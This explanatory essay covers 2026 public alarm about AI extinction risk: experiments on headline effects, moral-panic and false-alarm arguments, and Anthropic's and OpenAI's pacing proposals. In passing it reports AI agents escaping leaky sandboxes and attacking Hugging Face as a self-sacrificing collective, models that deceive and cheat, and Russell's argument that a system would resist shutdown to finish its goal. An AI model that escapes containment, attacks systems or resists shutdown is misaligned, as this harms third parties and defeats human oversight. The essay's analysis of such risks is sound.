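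Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened. Only the June study used all three measures.

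The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed. The p-value is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect. It is adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

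| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

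Only one of the seven changes goes in the direction the critics predict. In May, the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten, just short of statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi did not find this drop in their larger June study, which they ran partly to check the earlier findings. The June estimate makes a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. If anything, reading about extinction may make people slightly more worried about AI in general.

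This is good evidence against the idea that a person has a fixed stock of worry about AI, so that fear of extinction uses up what would have gone to deepfakes or biased software. But participants could rate both dangers highly, whereas newspapers, parliamentary committees and research funders have to choose between them because space, time and money are limited. These institutions also make their choices over months, while the experiments measured reactions to a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

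Researchers could investigate this by counting news stories, legislative hearings and research grants on existing harms before and after September 2026. They would need to look at totals as well as shares, because if the alarm doubled coverage of AI, stories about biased hiring software could become more common even as they made up a smaller share of it.

Quinnipiac published a poll after three weeks of headlines about AI causing extinction. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. More respondents also expected AI to do harm in their daily lives than expected it to do good. So the headlines had not driven out other worries, although a single poll can't show whether those worries would have been stronger without the headlines.

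A milder version of the complaint doesn't depend on extinction talk being false or insincere. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that works on the effects of automated systems, takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the outsized attention superintelligence receives when existing models already need urgent governance. Even someone who gives extinction a 10% chance could accept part of this claim about priorities.

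### What a bad motive would prove

If the critics are right that AI executives warn of extinction purely to raise money, the executives would give those warnings whether or not the danger was real. The warnings would then not be evidence either way, and they should leave people's beliefs unchanged. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% before hearing from Amodei should still put it at 5% afterwards, not at zero.

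Critics need arguments about AI itself to show that the danger is small, and some offer them. Seymour argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. In his view, it is a fixed mathematical function, and what researchers call its goals are regularities in its output. He thinks the extinction story starts by describing these regularities, then wrongly treats them as real causes that can generate new goals, such as self-preservation. But he accepts that attributing goals to a model can predict its behaviour well in a range of tests. For many purposes only the prediction matters, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face whether or not they wanted anything. Seymour's argument is stronger against the later steps of the story, in which an AI system acquires new aims and conceals them for a long time.

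Bode mainly argues that software is not about to gain human-level awareness. This does not address the fear he is attacking, at least as Coxon's post expressed it. Coxon warned of superintelligence, which is a matter of what a system can do, and a system might be extremely capable without being aware of anything. Jones points to the industry's record of bad predictions, such as Bill Gates's promise in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years. That record is a good reason to doubt technology executives' reassuring forecasts as much as their alarming ones.

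Some of the evidence that AI is dangerous doesn't depend on anyone's motives, including Amodei's. *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026) concedes that criminals could use AI agents to develop biological weapons or dismantle an energy grid, and describes the alarm about the speed and scale of automated hacking as "broadly authentic". Security experts interviewed for Peter Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* said that recorded incidents called for tighter oversight rather than panic. This evidence falls well short of showing that AI could cause extinction.

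The companies' motives matter most in deciding whom to trust with the remedy. If the warnings serve the companies, a government should be slow to let them choose the safety tests or set the limits, and should get its evidence from people with nothing to sell. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *AI's existential crisis*, argue that people should insist on more than promised economic growth in return for funding and fuelling a technology whose own makers call it an existential risk. Many people who fear extinction would agree, but they would probably disagree with the hype critics about whether an independent inspector should look first for a model that evades its overseers or for an insurer's software that wrongly denies patients care.

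## The view that the worried public is short-sighted

Some people instead accuse the public of lacking foresight. They think voters would delay a valuable technology, or let a rival develop it first, for fear of a disaster that won't happen. They differ over what voters have overlooked: past scares, the lives AI could save, China's ambitions, or how real computer programs differ from the villains in films.

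### Fear of every new technology

Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. In June 2023, a week after the heads of leading AI companies signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, he published an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world,'* (Guzman, 2023) reports that he complained of "hysterical fear and paranoia". He likened it to a moral panic. Sociologists use that term when alarm about a perceived threat to society surges suddenly and editors and politicians then amplify it.

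Andreessen argued that every new technology that matters has set off such a panic, including electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet. All of these are now part of ordinary life. He conceded that many technologies did lead to bad outcomes, so a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, published a month earlier, Grady and Castro (2023) argued from the same pattern that legislators should hold off on new AI laws until the hysteria dissipates.

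Andreessen's firm has since re-released a conversation about the essay, The a16z Show's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), with a summary in which he still explains why fears of existential catastrophe are misplaced. The re-release shows that the firm stands by the argument, but the recording dates from June 2023, so it doesn't show how Andreessen would answer the events of 2026.

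Others have applied the idea to those events. In *The Birth of a Panic*, an article for the conservative site PJ Media, Thorne (2026) lists AI with climate change and COVID among "waves of hysteria" and suspects that somebody orchestrated the reaction to Coxon's resignation. Basu reported that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested a "psyop" tied to election season and to the threat from open-source AI. Coordination might explain why the post spread so fast, but people also coordinate to spread true warnings.

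The psychologist Amy Orben describes the recurring pattern more carefully in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). She begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Many parents today would be glad if their child listened to radio drama. Orben thinks such panics go through four stages. People start to worry about a new technology, usually one that children have taken up. Politicians win attention by opposing it and leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists have no theory left over from the last technology, so they start again from nothing. Before they learn enough to guide policy, a newer technology arrives and people start to worry about that instead.

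Orben's account supports Andreessen less than it may appear to. In her account, evidence never settled the earlier fears, and people moved on to new ones. That nobody worries about radio any more is therefore weak evidence that the worry was mistaken. Her cases also concern children and the media, where the adults raising the alarm tend to think themselves immune. People who fear an AI catastrophe, some of whom build AI, expect that they would be among the victims.

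Orben also cites David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's harms are obvious, society has built so much around it that controlling it is slow and expensive. If he was right, legislators who wait for the hysteria to pass, as Grady and Castro advise, may wait too long. But Orben considers it extreme to restrict a technology until its makers have shown it to be harmless, and thinks people who propose this often forget the benefits.

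### How often were the alarms false?

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to count false alarms in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency. They gathered 88 cases in which somebody had claimed that a government over-regulated a minor or imaginary risk to health or the environment. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later science supported at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

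| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 |
| The critics had looked at only one of several risks | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The real risks included acid rain, the destruction of the ozone layer and asbestos in schools, all of which somebody had called overblown. The four false alarms were saccharin, irradiated food, a maize disease and swine flu, and only the first two were fears of a technology.

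The 1976 swine flu scare shows that a false alarm can do serious harm. After an outbreak at an army base, President Ford decided to vaccinate all Americans, saying "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution." The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the programme after about 40 million vaccinations because of reports of a rare neurological disease, including six deaths. Hansen and Tickner nevertheless doubt that Ford's decision was an overreaction, given what scientists knew at the time.

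Hansen and Tickner's count of 4 false alarms in 88 cases can't show how often a new warning will prove right. They took most of their cases from a few critics of regulation, so they had a list of alleged false alarms, not a sample of all warnings. The result is still embarrassing for those critics, because most of their own examples failed.

The definition also leaves out groundless fears that regulators did not act on. Many British parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they feared that it caused autism. Large studies found no link, yet the case does not count as a false alarm because no government restricted the vaccine. A test of whether the public panics should include such cases. The tally could also change because 32 cases are unresolved. If all of those risks turned out to be imaginary, they and the four false alarms would outnumber the real risks by 36 to 28.

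Even the figure of 28 is disputed. It goes back to Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the article labelled highly uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently but stand by their finding that genuine false alarms are few.

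A different selection of past warnings gives a less lopsided result. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University reviewed 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher had collected, and judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. Warnings were more often valid when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government agent or a campaign group, and when they did not appear amid other scares. Hype made no difference to whether a warning was valid. By these standards the AI alarm is a mixed case, since many of the people raising it are researchers but they raised it through social media posts and open letters.

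If 18 of 31 warnings were valid, "people always panic" is a poor reason to dismiss the next one. But this history doesn't show how often warnings of extinction are correct, because no one would survive to record one that came true.

The technology writer Andrew Sharp makes a narrower and better historical argument, about the people giving the warnings. Sharp (2026) recalls in *Some of All Fears* that in 2019 Amodei and others at OpenAI thought GPT-2, a feeble model by today's standards, was too dangerous to release. The writer Rutger Bregman, who used to agree with the sceptics, draws the opposite conclusion from the record. Bregman (2026) says in *Yes, you should panic about AI* that a small group of experts has been making insane-sounding predictions for ten years and has kept being right. But a good record of predicting how fast AI improves does not show that the experts are also right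 about whether it will kill anyone.

### Cures and growth forgone

In October 2023 Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths a form of murder. The entrepreneur Stephen Messer makes a more optimistic version of the argument in *The death of humanity* (2026), which promises "the most magical age in human history" and says that everyone promoting the story of extinction has something to sell.

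The best reason to take this view seriously is that the victims of delay are hard to see. If a pause in AI development delayed a cancer drug from 2032 to 2037, thousands of people would die without anyone knowing that the pause caused their deaths. Voters can picture a rogue machine much more easily than they can picture these deaths.

Food irradiation, one of Hansen and Tickner's four false alarms, is a small real example. Irradiation kills bacteria that make people ill, but worries about safety stopped American regulators from approving new uses for about twenty years from the late 1960s. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that the benefits of irradiation would probably exceed its costs by more than two to one. The loss to consumers was limited because better hygiene could prevent much of the same illness. A cure from AI might have no such substitute.

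A rough calculation shows what has to be true for delay to be worth it. Suppose that advanced AI would save a million lives a year, and that delaying it for five years would cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. The delay would cost 5 million lives. But there are about 8 billion people, and 1% of 8 billion is 80 million, so on average the delay would save 80 million. More generally, delay saves more lives than it costs if:

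cut in extinction risk × world population > lives AI would save each year × years of delay

With these numbers the break-even point is a cut of 0.0625 percentage points, or 1 in 1,600. Other assumptions give other answers:

| Lives AI would save each year | Cut in extinction risk | Lives lost through delay | Lives saved by delay, on average | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 point | 5 million | 80 million | Delay |
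| 1 million | 0.01 points | 5 million | 0.8 million | Go ahead |
| 30 million | 1 point | 150 million | 80 million | Go ahead |
| 30 million | 3 points | 150 million | 240 million | Delay |

The higher benefit, 30 million lives saved a year, would mean preventing about half of all deaths worldwide. Someone who expects AI to achieve that can accept a real risk of extinction and still want AI development to continue.

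The formula uses the amount by which a delay would reduce the risk of extinction, not the total risk. If the risk is 10% and researchers make no use of the extra five years, it will still be 10% at the end, and the delay will have caused deaths for no benefit. Delay could even raise the risk if a more careless developer takes the lead in the meantime.

The formula also counts only people alive today. Extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, whereas a delay would make them wait for a benefit, so anyone who gives future people much weight will accept a delay for a far smaller reduction in risk. Gold objects that nobody has data behind probabilities of doom, but that objection applies equally to forecasts of how many lives AI will save.

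Andreessen and Messer would presumably put the risk at roughly zero. On that estimate, delay cannot reduce it, and even a small benefit justifies going ahead. But then they disagree with the public about how dangerous AI is, and pointing to the cures doesn't resolve that disagreement. Not every restriction would prevent the cures, either. A ban on superintelligence could still let doctors and drug researchers use existing models and build specialised ones.

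### Handing the lead to China

President Trump attacked the alarm about AI in September 2026, claiming that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that "the only one that is happy about it is China" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He argued that any slowdown would squander America's lead. Andreessen had made the same case in his 2023 essay, which called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all.

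This argument can be persuasive even to people who think AI is dangerous. If American companies alone slowed down, Chinese companies could carry on, and the world would face much the same danger a little later, with the Chinese government in control of the most powerful systems. A voter who wants AI slowed may not have thought about that.

Trump's other reasons are weaker, and they don't fit together well. He says the danger is a hoax, but also that AI needs one guardrail, "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that his administration has already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. It is hard to see what he is guarding against if the danger is imaginary, and if it is real, a guardrail that consists of one man will be gone when he leaves office. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion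 and bankruptcy". He meant this as grounds for suspicion, but executives who ask for rules that could ruin them are, if anything, more likely to be sincere.

Altman answered the China argument by saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He asked the US government to help with international coordination, since a slowdown that bound both countries would give neither the lead. Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) describes both Europe and China as calling for guardrails. That is encouraging, but China's warnings are ambiguous. The day before Trump's posts, its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI endangered national security, according to RTL Today. He worried that foreign powers would use it to threaten social order, but he also called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition", so he might want a treaty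 or might want China to win that competition.

The value of a lead also depends on the danger. Being ahead helps against misuse by a hostile government, because it gives a country time to build defences. It helps much less against loss of control, since an American system that its makers cannot control is no safer than a foreign one. A lead can also give companies time for safety work. If the United States is as far ahead as Trump believes, its companies can slow down somewhat without losing their lead.

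### Killer robots from the cinema

In defining AI, Andreessen (2023) said that it is not killer software and robots that spring to life and decide to murder the human race, "like you see in the movies". Trump mocked the idea of robots "marching into our Cities". Both imply that the public is treating a film plot as a realistic prediction.

Yann LeCun has made the most serious version of this argument. He was chief AI scientist at Meta and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Humans have both because they evolved as social animals that compete for status, but intelligence alone does not make a machine want power.

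LeCun's view has not softened. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he also called Amodei "deluded". In Seoul on 12 October, he said that AI taking over the world was just science fiction and that current AI was not smart enough to control humanity (Park, 2026, in a Korean report for iNews24). He said that outside mathematics and software development, today's AI reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. He expects gradual progress in many fields, which would rule out a superhuman AI arriving suddenly. He added that, with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft.

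LeCun's exception for mathematics and software is a large one, because AI researchers rely heavily on both. A system that excelled at little else could still speed up work on its successor. His comparison with jets is also less reassuring than it sounds. Jets are safe because engineers learned from decades of crashes and regulators certify each design before it carries passengers. Most voters in the AIPI poll wanted something similar for AI smarter than humans.

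*'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun blames the summer's rogue-agent incidents on leaks in sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies test their models. That explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked another company's systems. LeCun's explanation also supports one of the public's complaints. If frontier companies cannot seal a test environment, they were badly prepared for a foreseeable accident, whatever one thinks about superintelligence.

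Researchers who fear loss of control mostly agree with LeCun that machines have no inborn desire for power. They worry that an AI system pursuing some ordinary goal will resist being switched off because it can't finish the job if it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. LeCun and Zador have a good argument against fearing a power-hungry machine like the Terminator, but it doesn't rule out this possibility.

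Sharp asks a more practical question: how would an AI kill people? He points out that biological weapons are difficult to make, that nuclear launches require several humans to act, and that banks keep backups disconnected from any network. He accuses AI leaders of assuming that people would be powerless to respond. The obstacles he lists are real, and anyone who predicts extinction should explain how an AI would get past them. How long they will last depends on how capable AI becomes. For instance, requiring several people to approve a launch offers less protection against a system that is good at deceiving people.

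It is also unclear how many worried people are thinking of films about killer robots. The most common worries that Slingshot Strategies recorded, such as job loss, have little to do with the plots of those films.

### Ignorance or a different idea of risk?

The film argument rests on a broader assumption, which researchers call the knowledge-deficit model, that people fear a technology because they don't understand it and will calm down once somebody explains it. Sharp holds a sympathetic version. He thinks AI anxiety is rational, and that "millions of normal people" are understandably frightened because jobs and families leave them no time to notice how often AI insiders have overreacted. He wants the public to treat those insiders as "fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong".

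Researchers criticise the deficit model partly because the experts can be the ones who lack knowledge. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear accident reached their hills in 1986. Government scientists told the farmers that restrictions on selling their sheep would last about three weeks, but on some farms they lasted for years. The scientists had based their estimate on how radioactive caesium behaves in clay, and the hills had acidic, peaty soil. They also ignored things the farmers knew about grazing. The farmers came to distrust the experts because of what they had seen, not because they misunderstood the science.

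Knowledge also changes attitudes less than the model predicts. Nick Allum and colleagues (2008) pooled surveys from 40 countries and found only a weak link between knowing more science and viewing it favourably. A further difficulty with AI is that the experts disagree. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, who both signed the statement on extinction, so a voter who deferred to the winners would still have to choose between them.

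The psychologist Paul Slovic offered another explanation for why the public and experts disagree about risk. In the late 1970s he, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students both put nuclear power first, while a group of risk experts put it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each activity or technology causes in a typical year.

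The two groups of lay people ranked nuclear power first because they thought a bad year could be a disaster. When the researchers asked them to estimate deaths in an ordinary year, both groups gave nuclear power the fewest of any item on the list.

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reported that lay judgements of risk depended heavily on what he called dread. People dread a hazard more when they feel they cannot control it, when it could kill many people at once, and when the people who bear the risk are not the ones who benefit. They also judge hazards by how new and poorly understood they are. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Slovic concluded that lay people sometimes lack information, but that their idea of risk is richer than the experts' and includes legitimate concerns that expert assessments leave out.

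An AI catastrophe would score high on nearly all of these qualities. Someone could therefore accept a low estimate of its probability, know a good deal about AI and still want it regulated more strictly than cars, which kill over a million people a year. The calculation about delay counted only lives, so it left out these qualities, including whether the people at risk had agreed to the risk. People who accuse the companies of gambling mainly object to that lack of consent.

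Slovic's findings describe how people judge risks and don't show that they judge them well. Dread may have led the public to misjudge nuclear power. Hansen and Tickner cite John Graham's argument that caution after the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident stopped new construction and left the United States deeply dependent on fossil fuels. They reply that the industry was in trouble well before the accident, mainly because reactors cost so much. By late 1975, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished plants. But if Graham is even partly right, Americans accepted decades of air pollution they hardly noticed to avoid a rare disaster they dreaded. Andreessen fears that caution about AI will similarly leave diseases untreated.

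## The companies' answer: the danger is real and careful builders should stay in front

Leaders of the frontier companies mostly share the public's fear but draw a different conclusion from it. Anthropic's leaders have made the fullest case that a careful developer should help to build powerful AI even though it is dangerous. Their argument has four steps:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI, because many companies and governments can.
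2. How dangerous it turns out to be depends on the choices of the people who build it.
3. A careful company at the front can study the dangers as they appear and set norms that its rivals copy.
4. If that company left the field, less careful developers would take its place.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November), Amodei (2026) defended the second step against people who picture AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks developers can make the risks "very small" by training models carefully, looking inside them and holding them back when something looks wrong. If he is right, Coxon's word "gambling" is slightly off, because developers can improve their odds and gamblers cannot, but developers would still be betting with other people's lives.

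The third step explains why Anthropic wants to lead the field rather than just take part in it. Amodei argued in his September essay that today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers who work with them can learn how AI systems go wrong. He also believes a leading company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

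OpenAI's leaders rely less on the claim that they are the careful ones. In their post of 30 November, Altman and Brockman argued that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, and that countries need capable AI for their security (OpenAI).

The first step proves less than it seems to. Even if nobody can prevent powerful AI, one company's withdrawal might still delay it.

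### When taking part lowers the risk

Amodei claims that a company run on these lines could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which the company did not exist. He also admits to "a real tension", because a company in the lead can pull others upward with more force but also speeds up the whole field. Together, those two statements give a condition that taking part has to meet:

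risk the company removes > risk it adds by racing + risk from its own models

The table works through two cases. All the numbers are invented.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe (invented numbers) | Condition holds | Condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| If the careful company stays out | 20% | 20% |
| Removed by its safety research and the norms it sets | −6 points | −6 points |
| Added because rivals speed up to keep pace | +2 points | +7 points |
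| Added by accidents with its own models | +1 point | +1 point |
| If the careful company takes part | 17% | 22% |

The company is equally careful in both cases, and its models are equally safe. In the second case it does harm only because its rivals react more strongly to its lead. So evidence that Anthropic takes more care than its competitors is not enough to determine whether the world is safer with Anthropic in it.

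Comparing the company to a world without it is also generous to the company. Suppose that in the first case it chose to stay a few months behind the leader. It might remove 5 points of risk instead of 6 but no longer cause its rivals to speed up, which would bring the total down to 16%. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. The AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026) responds to that concession in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic's lead draws others into the race to superintelligence as well as the race to the top, and that Anthropic's "top" is "still woefully inadequate" in any case.

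Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, but researchers could look for signs of both effects. They could check whether rivals adopted a safety practice after Anthropic did, and whether they shortened their tests or brought releases forward after an Anthropic launch. Amodei's story about recruits is evidence of the first effect, but not very strong evidence because, as Mowshowitz points out, candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice they don't much care about. Amodei does not estimate how much Anthropic has accelerated the field, so his essays don't show that the condition holds.

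Even if it does hold, 17% is a terrible risk, and slowing every company at once might lower it much further. But the companies face a collective action problem, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma. A company that believes its own argument should therefore want limits that bind everyone, and in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI began to ask for them.

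### How the position moved in 2026

In January, Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI was untenable. He said the recipe for building it was too simple, and that if democratic countries held back, authoritarian ones would carry on, with no way to make them stop. By June he was complaining that governments were slow, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

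The attack on Hugging Face in July changed the tone at OpenAI. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and told a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as believing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, set out the company's policy on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, and it wanted Congress to pass mandatory rules for the few companies at the frontier.

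Amodei's September essay, which Altman and Musk endorsed, reversed much of what he had written in January. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", some sacrificing themselves for the group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

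Amodei proposed three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could verify the companies' promises. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators. Amodei thought that slowing down enough to gain an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, though he did not propose halting training.

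In his November essay, he turned this into an outline for legislation. He wants the law to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. He also wants it to set a speed limit that prevents full recursive self-improvement and to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

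He also announced two steps Anthropic would take alone. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that the wait could grow over time. Anthropic also postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports Amodei saying that the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.

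Altman and Brockman published their proposal for shared limits on superintelligence a few hours later. They wrote that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

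They do suggest a measure. Pachocki had proposed perplexity the week before, and OpenAI calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ". A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then:

loss = average of −ln *p*

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 in 10 would have a loss of about 2.3 and a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Better models score lower, so a limit would be a minimum score.

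Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but doubted that loss alone could support a limit. Loss describes a model only as it is after pre-training, before companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, to teach it skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. Kaplan also thought that the measure was easy to game and that a limit on it would push companies to shift effort to reinforcement learning.

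The two companies were also trying to limit different things. OpenAI's proposal concerns how capable a model is, while Anthropic's waiting period concerns how the company uses it. A very capable model that took no part in AI research would comply with Anthropic's rule but might break OpenAI's. A weaker model that helped design its successor the day after its training ended could break Anthropic's rule while complying with OpenAI's.

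The exchange of loss curves is modest evidence for a race to the top, since companies rarely share such data and Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind." But OpenAI shared first, and if rivals can set good examples too, Anthropic is less essential to the race than its argument suggests.

### The critics' reply

The Center for AI Safety organised the 2023 statement on extinction that Amodei signed. On 18 November it published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses his company, Anthropic, of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. The signatories conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and reject its "reckless attempt to amass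 power in the name of the greater good".

Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes how varied the signatories are. They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow; Soares, who campaigns against building superintelligence at all; and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants AI development to speed up. Verdon and Soares can hardly have the same objection to racing, so the list shows wide distrust of Anthropic rather than agreement on what it should do. A few signatories, such as the head of the start-up River AI, run AI companies themselves.

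The organisers singled out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company, and they timed the statement to come before its stock market flotation (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). Much of the charge is therefore one of hypocrisy, but a hypocritical company could still lower the total risk. The accusation that Anthropic weakened its pledges does more damage to its argument. If rivals copy its good practices, they can also copy its retreats, and it would then remove less than the six points of risk in the invented example. Its reputation also matters, because the race to the top depends on talented people choosing Anthropic for its caution. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that the company was losing allies in the safety movement that helped to create it.

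Others accept that Amodei means to slow down but think he is offering far too little. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He took Amodei's September proposal to mean slowing to 50, though he thought the driver needed to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changed the 50 to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI from the start of runaway self-improvement to the level he fears. On that assumption, the six waits would add 84 days in total.

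Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a "first small step", and his theory implies that a company acting alone should take small steps. If Anthropic waited a year while its rivals carried on, it would lose the lead that is supposed to give it influence. But a company with no intention of slowing down would give the same explanation. Outsiders can best judge whether Anthropic is sincere by watching whether it backs laws that would put it at a disadvantage. In his November essay, Amodei opposed weakening AI companies' liability for harm and said states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Both positions could prove expensive for Anthropic.

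A deeper disagreement concerns how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a great difference. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, believes that making the risk very small would take many years. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so in his view a slowdown at home would not be enough. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown binding both countries. He accepts part of the companies' argument as a last resort. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China".

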